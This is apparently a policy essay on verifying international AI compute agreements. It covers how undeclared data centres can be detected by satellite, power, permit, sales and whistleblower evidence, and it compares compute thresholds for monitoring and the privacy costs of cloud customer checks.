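AI chips give off a great deal of heat, and the equipment that removes it is hard to miss on a large site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Satellites can also track construction. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show a fan, but frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof.

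Sharper images also reveal a site's size. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Its cooling-tower model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building that size, because the equipment was a different type of cooler. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

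Measuring a site is easier than finding one. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, then found the buildings by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing what stood on it with an Amazon site in Indiana. Most of their discoveries begin with news, company announcements, social media or someone else's database. The operator of a secret data centre would not announce it, so Epoch AI's record is only weak evidence that a searcher could find one without a tip.

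Each method needs something different from the people who control the site or the territory.

| Method | What it can show | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling, generators, substations, construction | Images, but nobody's permission |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail and from the side | Access to the airspace |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | The utility's cooperation |
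| Vibration and noise sensors | Machinery running at a suspected site | A position close to the site |
| Permits | Address, owner, generator capacity | A government that publishes them |
| Sales records | Who bought the chips | Cooperation from sellers, or power to compel it |
| Interviews | Sites missing from the declaration | Access to staff and contractors |
| Whistleblower programme | The existence and address of a site | Someone who knows, and a safe way to report |
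| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | A capable agency |

Electricity use is a good clue for finding the largest sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) compares a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to a small city. Such a site needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Finding a smaller site usually requires the utility's records, which don't show whether the electricity is used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of ten megawatts could also belong to a paper mill, a smelter or a large hospital. It could also be a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 of these, with an estimated 10,275 megawatts between them, or 75 megawatts each on average. Power records therefore produce a list of places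 to visit, which Scher and colleagues accept might include every aluminium smelter.

### How small a site can a searcher find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) estimate how detection of undeclared data centres changes with their size. The last column of the table below is a separate calculation that uses the figure of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per H100 from earlier sections.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides the site | If somebody hides it | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
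|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not certain to be found | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign | 79 years |

The last column is fairly reassuring if the aim is to stop runs of 10^26 FLOP, because a single small hidden site would take years to complete one. (Training spread over many small sites is a separate problem.) An ordinary search should find a site with the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that their owners are actively concealing, and that range includes 32,000.

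A stricter limit on training makes undeclared data centres much harder to find, because smaller ones can exceed it. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. They calculate that 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach that in 12 days and 100 could reach it in 117.

#### Why the line is at ten megawatts

Cooling equipment provides part of the evidence. Large cooling towers are economical only above five to ten megawatts, and 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, though 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data centre's towers stand in tall groups on the ground, unlike the smaller rooftop units on some commercial buildings.

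A one-megawatt data centre uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling resembles the packaged air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings.

The rest of the evidence comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

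Four sites is a very small sample, and a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so this classifier could stop working anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give its false-alarm rate, which would matter in a real search. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 ordinary buildings, inspectors would make 1,000 unnecessary visits.

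Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. They argue that it is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in open research. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that they haven't investigated active concealment enough, so the estimates for hidden sites are the least certain in the paper.

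The ten-megawatt line is a limit on heat, so the amount of computing that fits below it will grow. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's public data, as of 30 November 2026, have between about 790 and 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, so Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 1,000 is reasonable today. But if computing power per watt keeps rising by 60% a year, a new ten-megawatt site could hold about 25,000 H100-equivalents two years from now.

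#### How many places to look

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts. Their estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts was 10,000 to 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use the count of sites above ten megawatts, say it is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

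An international inspectorate could plausibly visit 1,325 buildings. Visiting 30,000 would be a huge undertaking and would still miss small sites that nobody had labelled as data centres. A site drawing 100 kilowatts would not stand out among the millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers in the United States alone.

### How many chips could be in hidden sites?

Searchers can also subtract the chips whose locations are known from the total number in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified buildings for only 15%.

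That 15% is out of date. Epoch AI now estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database covered 13 sites in the United States when it opened in November 2025, and 86 sites with about 44% of capacity by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By the end of November it had 99 sites. Some of this growth must come from very large new sites, but much of it comes from researchers looking harder. The missing half is therefore mostly sites that researchers have not yet added. Epoch AI generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

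#### The upper bound

The ownership figures allow a rough limit on hidden capacity:

- 20.2 million chips − 15.7 million traced to named companies = 4.5 million
- Of those 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China as a group and 3.4 million to other owners.
- Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

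They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very weak, since a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A cluster of that size would be about as large as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of computing equipment. Someone searching satellite images would very likely notice such a site, so the physical signs limit the size of a single hidden site more tightly than the chip count does. The count is more useful as a rough guide to the total across all hidden sites.

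Even as a guide to the total, this figure could be too low, though it is probably too high. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists neoclouds, national AI projects, businesses and scientific laboratories among the "Other" owners, and these are unlikely to have pooled their chips in secret.

But the bound could also be too low. Epoch AI's data covers who owns chips, not where they are, so some of the 15.7 million traced chips could be in undeclared buildings too. The bound also excludes chips that came out after Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

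The underlying data has errors about as large as the bound. In April, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from "Other" because it hadn't subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips properly (*Changelog*, 2026). It describes this as around 5% of total capacity, which suggests that the 20.2 million "chips" are really H100-equivalents. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them.

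### Permits and sales records

Searchers can use documents to find sites that are hard to recognise from above. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and many local governments put the applications online. An application may include the address, the owner, the number of generators and even blueprints. Permits can also help check other evidence. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

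Permits are most useful for finding a data centre when the company behind it is following the rules but hasn't told the AI regulator about the site. Permitting practices differ between countries, and a government with a secret project would have no reason to publish its permits.

Sales records are harder to avoid. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. For countries checking on each other, they rate sales records as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. Their rating for satellite and aerial images drops to "somewhat useful" at 1,000 H100-equivalents, and they list no use for them at 100. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and a sales record identifies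 the buyer but doesn't show which building the chips are in.

Trade statistics can reveal missing chips without any seller's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Investigators could examine this trade route, but they would still have to find out where in China the servers went.

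### People who know about a site

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and open-source information only as supplements because they consider these sources less robust.

Whistleblower programmes would give staff a private way to report a narrow set of violations, and an incentive to do so. Keeping the reports private and narrow should make companies and governments less afraid of losing unrelated secrets. These programmes have precedents in other fields.

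Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective insider reporting is, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A simple calculation shows how much these factors matter. If 200 people know about a secret site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 30 people, it is 26%. If the 200 people are more loyal and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting, it is 18%.

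Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume each person decides independently. A government would choose people it trusted, and the same fear of punishment would keep all of them quiet. Many workers also wouldn't realise they had anything to report. A technician who installs chillers knows that the building is a data centre, but probably doesn't know that it is missing from a confidential declaration.

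Interviews could help with that second problem. Scher and colleagues suggest talking to cooling technicians, hardware vendors and data-centre operators as well as AI researchers. An interviewer can ask technicians where they have worked and compare their answers with the declared sites, so the technicians don't need to know that a violation took place. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of interviewing people who do know depends on whether they can lie undetected. They add that better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

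Researchers disagree about how far to rely on whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks at every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, because they supply information that foreign inspectors couldn't otherwise get. Baker and colleagues say in their summary that each of the six layers, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, but in their table they describe the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers as unclear. The table's assessment is more plausible, at least where a state chooses the staff and can punish their families.

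I would still start a whistleblower programme early, because it costs little and a single good tip can give a searcher an address. The searcher then only has to confirm what is there, using satellite images, electricity records and ground sensors. The ten-megawatt limit applies to recognising a site among thousands of other buildings, so a searcher who already suspects one building can probably confirm a smaller site.

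National intelligence agencies can search without the other country's consent, through informants, hacking and intercepted communications. Intercepts are limited because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues also note that intelligence work is more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third parties to check. A government that learns of a site from an informant may be unable to prove to others that it exists without exposing that person.

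### A company hiding from its government, or a state from its rival

Scher and colleagues propose an ambitious timetable for locating chips after an agreement takes effect. Authorities would begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those above 16 within two years. The later deadlines seem hard to reconcile with Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that detection gets much worse below 10,000.

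The two papers largely address different situations. Scher and colleagues rely on owners to declare their chips and on governments to collect sales records, inspect buildings and pay people to hand over small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten's size limits are for sites that remain hidden after the declarations.

A national regulator is well placed to find a company's undeclared data centre because it can ask utilities which customers use 40 megawatts around the clock, require Nvidia's distributors to name their customers, and inspect sites in person. I expect a competent regulator would find a site with 32,000 H100s fairly quickly, but one with a few hundred chips could go unnoticed for years.

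When a state hides a site from a rival, it may control the utility, the permits and the airspace, leaving the rival to rely on satellites, intelligence and defectors. Combining imperfect methods can still help. Two independent methods that each have a 60% chance of finding a site have an 84% chance together. But the state will try to defeat both, so their failures won't be independent and the real figure will be lower. For a treaty between the United States and China, this leaves a serious gap in detecting sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

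## How much compute should bring a site under monitoring?

The threshold determines whether a hidden site with 10,000 H100s breaks any rule, and how many people have to comply. A threshold of 100,000 H100s would affect only a few companies with enormous data center campuses, while a threshold of 16 would also affect university departments and start-ups. There are serious proposals at both ends of that range.

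### What a threshold can measure

A threshold on a training run is set in total FLOP and mainly binds the developer. If a run moves between clouds, only the developer can easily add up its FLOP. The run crosses the threshold partway through, so an authority that wants to act before then has to rely on the developer's forecast.

A threshold on a cluster's computing speed, measured in FLOP/s, applies to whoever owns or operates the hardware. Inspectors can check it by counting chips before the cluster is used, but it applies equally to clusters that train frontier models and clusters that forecast the weather.

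A threshold on access binds the companies that sell or rent out chips, according to who their customers are. The November 2026 US rule on remote access works this way, with a limit of 12,000,000 TPP. Because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, it converts easily:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

That is the speed of 758 H100s. Converting speed into the size of a training run also requires assuming a duration and an efficiency. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, one H100 performs 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, and 758 perform 2.4 × 10^24.

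Even FLOP/s is ambiguous unless a rule specifies the precision. Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but about 50,000 at 8-bit. Scher and colleagues would count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

A speed figure also leaves out memory and networking, which limit how close a cluster can get to its nominal speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would keep measures of these for follow-up checks, because it considers them too complicated and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

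### The thresholds on one scale

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four proposals for international agreements. Scher and colleagues wrote one, and Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote another. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues and an essay by Anthony Aguirre, whose figures are in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The next table converts the hardware thresholds to H100s at 16-bit speed.

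| Threshold | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 5 × 10^22 | The chips must be in a declared, monitored site |
| Miotti and colleagues: 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 3 × 10^23 | The operator needs a licence |
| November 2026 US rule: 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Serving covered companies requires an export licence |
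| Aguirre: 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | The chips need regular permission to keep working |
| Miotti and colleagues: 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | Prohibited |
| Executive Order 14110: 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | The owner had to report the cluster |
| Aguirre: 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | Running a model at this speed is prohibited |

The two reporting thresholds in Executive Order 14110 were poorly matched. A developer would have had to report a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but a cluster of 32,000 H100s, which can complete that run in 90 days, was too small to report.

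The thresholds on training runs convert to the number of H100s needed to reach them in 90 days.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | Scher and colleagues, for monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | Scher and colleagues, as a ban on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | Scher and colleagues, as a ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | The EU's AI Act, for extra duties; Aguirre, for registration; Miotti and colleagues, for licensing |
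| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53, for reporting and other duties |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues, as a ban |

Koopmanschap and Barten also list Al Ramiah and colleagues as proposing a ban at 10^25 FLOP, but this seems to overstate their position. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s only as examples of thresholds that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing them triggers closer scrutiny.

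### Sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the widest proposal in the table. They propose an international agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

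The agreement would cover any set of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, and three in the same building exceed it. Chips in different places count as one set if they are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a job.

Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, place them in declared facilities and submit a register, although a search timetable in the same paper allows up to two years for the smallest. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was and accept inspectors, but a laboratory with three servers might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They would treat a broken chip as working until the technical body certified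 its destruction.

The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

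The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the slower speed used in the tables, they would take about 18 days and five years. An unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that should have had approval, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would cross the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, and say it might have to fall to eight H100s.

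Scher and colleagues deliberately set the training ban below the frontier. They argue that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, so the limit should leave a wide margin. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) had recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT.

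The 16-chip limit makes sense only alongside a training ban about this strict. Sixteen H100s would need almost 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. A regulator concerned with runs of that size has little reason to track three servers at a university.

### Thousands of chips for several months

Baker and colleagues prefer a limit of thousands of chips for several months. This is similar in scale to the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP, which 3,200 H100s would reach in 90 days. They add that a limit of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, because frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025.

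There are two main arguments against a lower threshold. It would bring inspectors closer to small clusters and eventually to consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, because most verification relies on sampling and estimates, and a small violation can look like ordinary error.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their scope may leave out some dangerous activity, because people may not need to run a frontier model at large scale to do harm with it.

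Baker and colleagues also expect the threshold to rise as the frontier moves. They think it is probably impossible to prevent violations at a given level of compute or capability forever, so they want verification to show governments what the newest models can do early enough to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Scher and colleagues instead want a limit that prevents a fixed level of danger, and that limit may have to fall. I think this difference in aim explains more of the gap between a threshold of 16 chips and one of thousands than any technical disagreement does.

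### How many sites each threshold covers

Lower thresholds make it harder to escape monitoring by splitting a job, but they cover many more sites. The table below shows both effects. The middle column is the world's total of roughly 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, divided by each threshold. The last column is the number of sites just below the threshold needed to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, if splitting the run did not slow it down.

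| Threshold in H100s | Most clusters of this size that could exist | Sites needed to train unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,260,000 | 2,010 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 320 |
| 758 | 27,000 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 1 |

The middle column gives upper limits, and the real numbers must be much lower because the largest owners keep so many of their chips in very big clusters. Pilz and Heim's estimates are a better guide. They estimate that up to about 1,325 data centres are above ten megawatts (enough for 10,000 H100s) and up to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts (enough for 100 H100s). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the number above one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, lies between those two figures. Many of these data centres have no AI chips, but a regulator might have to contact them to find that out.

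There doesn't seem to be an estimate for 16 chips. The November 2026 rule covers far fewer sites than its row suggests, because it counts only access by companies from certain countries.

It is easier to estimate how many models a training compute threshold will cover. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator can manage that many, although a fixed threshold covers more models every year as compute gets cheaper.

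I would initially set the threshold for a national register of sites near 1,000 H100s. Someone trying to avoid registration would need more than thirty separate sites, and owners of smaller sites would have nothing to file. Registration takes little work, so its threshold can be low. Sensors and resident inspectors are much more burdensome, so 10,000 chips seems a more reasonable starting point for those. Both numbers would need regular review.

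### Training spread over many sites

Executive Order 14110 counted a cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre with fast links between them. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that developers might avoid such a rule by training across several sites. It adds that in one section of the order, even the 10^26 test for models counted only training done in a data centre large enough to count as a cluster.

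Progress in distributed training has made this more plausible. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research from Google DeepMind in which training worked about as well with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. They conclude that limits on networking alone may soon stop being useful.

Public training runs over the internet have been much smaller than frontier runs. INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, has about 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens (pieces of text). Its training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The run would have needed approval under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, but it used less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. It is also two years old and used the public internet, so it is weak evidence of what a company could do with private fibre between its own buildings.

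A rule can count separate sites together if they work on the same job, as the November 2026 rule does for linked data centres and Scher and colleagues do in their definition of a cluster. This deals with the legal loophole, but an authority still has to discover that the sites are working together. If nobody declares them, it has to find several small sites instead of one large one, and sites below about ten megawatts are much harder to find.

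Scher and colleagues also limit each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simplest kind of distributed training, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 80 billion. Developers can get around this by storing numbers less precisely or splitting the model between sites, but both make the work harder. The limit also stops someone from building an unmonitored cluster of slow chips with enough memory for a very large model.

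Uncomfortably few sites would be needed to break the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Twenty-one clusters of 16 H100s could reach that total in 90 days, and five could reach it in about a year. A group with five sites and $2.5 million could therefore do prohibited training without any single site exceeding the hardware limit. The group would still break the rule on linked clusters, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit.

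### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, assume a threefold gain each year, or 27-fold over three years.

- A run of 10^24 FLOP in three years' time would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 today.
- To keep preventing the same models, the 10^24 ban would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22.
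- The 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100.
- Matching a run of 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1,200 H100s for 90 days, instead of 32,000.

At this rate, a register with a threshold of 1,000 H100s would lose most of its margin in three years. A developer could then use two unregistered sites to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP.

The rate is quite uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which gives a total gain over three years of about 6 to 150 times. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to about three chips at the slow end and a tenth of a chip at the fast end. The study measured results by how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are.

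Progress isn't steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from the same study that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and a regulator might get no warning of the next such invention.

Proposals differ a lot on what to do if compute thresholds become less effective. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms, because they think monitoring would otherwise eventually have to extend to home computers. Baker and colleagues expect thresholds to become less effective over time, and suggest that governments that need longer to prepare could regulate chip manufacturing, and perhaps algorithmic experiments that need a lot of compute.

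Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The panel would lower it if a model reached a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than any earlier model had needed. This is sensible for progress that developers publish or regulators can test, but a company that made a discovery in secret on a small, exempt cluster probably wouldn't report it to the panel.

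### Compute spent after the main training run

Developers used to spend most of a model's compute on pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns from a large body of text. They now spend more on reinforcement learning afterwards, and on letting the finished model work longer on each answer. A threshold based only on pre-training compute misses both.

Scher and colleagues define training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that predate the agreement, since many of those models have published weights that can't be withdrawn. They put the training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the V3 base model, and 3 × 10^24 for V3. These figures are rough, but the difference between them is several times the 10^23 limit, so the limit would probably stop someone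 from turning an old model into a reasoning model in the same way.

Aguirre goes further and counts all the computing that contributed to a model. If a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, a process called distillation, its total includes the training of both. This prevents a developer from reporting a low total for an advanced model by leaving out the compute used to train the larger one. But a developer that trains on the answers of a rival's chatbot probably doesn't know how much compute the rival used, and its cloud provider certainly doesn't.

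Compute used to run a model is harder to limit. Longer thinking time doesn't change a model's weights, so Scher and colleagues don't count it as training. They acknowledge early signs that compute used this way can improve results. They say their agreement would probably still be enough if governments adopted it soon. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would need more invasive controls on its use.

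Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on running models, but which models reach it depends heavily on how an authority measures the rate. He defines the rate as the compute behind each new output divided by the time between outputs, and treats the speed of the whole cluster as a good approximation. By that measure, a model running on 6% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would reach the limit. If an authority counted each user's conversation separately, almost nothing would reach it.

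Thresholds on hardware avoid most of these problems. A site with 10,000 H100s stays on the same side of the threshold whether its chips are used for pre-training, reinforcement learning or answering users. This is a good reason to use FLOP/s or a chip count to decide which sites to monitor, even if the rules for models still depend on total FLOP.

### Is compute a good enough proxy for danger?

Critics object that none of these numbers measures danger. One training run of 10^25 FLOP could produce a weather model, while another of the same size could produce a system that breaks into computer networks. Egan and Heim accept that some dangerous models need little compute. A regulator could therefore spend most of its effort on harmless sites and miss a dangerous one.

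Some supporters of thresholds accept much of this. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests find only the dangers testers think to look for. Compute is more practical because a developer can estimate it in advance and others can check it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents thresholds as a way to identify potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. It only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its most closely regulated class, and the European Commission can change the figure as technology improves.

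This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, which the next stage of scrutiny can clear, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody examines. To reduce that problem, Aguirre would also classify models by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. A model strong in two of these would require registration, and one strong in all three would require approval before training, even if it used little compute. These criteria are closer to what people worry about, but a landlord or chip seller has no way to apply them.

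Compute is easier to defend as a test for which sites to monitor than as a test for which models to allow. The owner of a harmless site above a reporting threshold has to do some paperwork, whereas under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a harmless model above the threshold could not be built unless the authorities granted an exception.

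## What are the costs and dangers of wider monitoring?

Having to report a site means some paperwork for its owner, but critics of wider monitoring worry about more serious problems. More people would hold customers' records, and someone might gain the power to cut off access to computing. Small cloud companies could struggle to comply, and customers could move to chips that nobody monitors.

Much of the written evidence comes from comments by companies and civil-liberties groups on the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for know-your-customer checks in the cloud.

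### Privacy and trade secrets

The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to find out which customers were foreign. Providers would have had to keep those customers' names, addresses, and payment details, along with the IP address and time of every log-in, until two years after the account closed. They would also have had to report certain of those customers' training runs.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), an American civil-liberties group, supported the proposal's aim but argued that the reporting duty would break the Stored Communications Act. Under that Act, a government agency needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get a subscriber's name, address or means of payment from a company that sells storage or processing to the public. The Act covers most cloud providers, and the proposal would have made them hand over the same details without a subpoena,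 order or warrant. The Act's emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Commerce was relying on a general emergency-powers law, which CDT said can't override a specific law like the Stored Communications Act. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* makes the same legal argument.

I find this argument persuasive, but it rules out only automatic reports. CDT accepted that keeping the records would be legal, and investigators could still get them with a subpoena. Heim and colleagues recommend nearly the same arrangement for most cloud records.

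CDT still thought the record-keeping was disproportionate, because it applied to every foreign customer, would create a store of personal data that hackers might steal, and conflicted with European rules that often require companies to delete data they no longer use. CDT also expected cloud providers to demand passports or green cards from Americans, including journalists and dissidents. This seems somewhat overstated, because the proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a US person. However, a provider might have trouble confirming where an online customer is.

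The best reply is that these objections are mostly to the proposal's breadth. The proposal covered the smallest accounts because hackers need only a few servers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, identity checks start at the compute needed for a frontier model, and very few journalists buy that much.

A high threshold doesn't protect trade secrets, though, because the customers above it are mostly AI developers. Welch and Fist (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, ask whether a French AI lab would want its American cloud provider tracking what kinds of models it develops, since the two are often competitors. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), from a group of industry associations, says providers don't readily have information on customers' training or security practices. A provider would therefore have to ask a competitor for its secrets. A better rule would limit the provider's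 duty to chip-hours and dates, which it has from billing, and let the developer send anything more sensitive straight to the regulator.

### Who could misuse the records, or the off switch?

A government that could see who uses large amounts of compute, and order cloud companies to cut someone off, would have a lot of power over its opponents. It might use that power against a rival's campaign or a company that had criticised it.

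The 2024 proposal included a limited version of this power. According to Welch and Fist, Commerce could have ordered US clouds to refuse a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or every customer in a country with many such users. Clouds would have had 180 days to comply, and an order would have lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Companies can exert similar pressure without any law. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia recently limited data centres' Chinese business.

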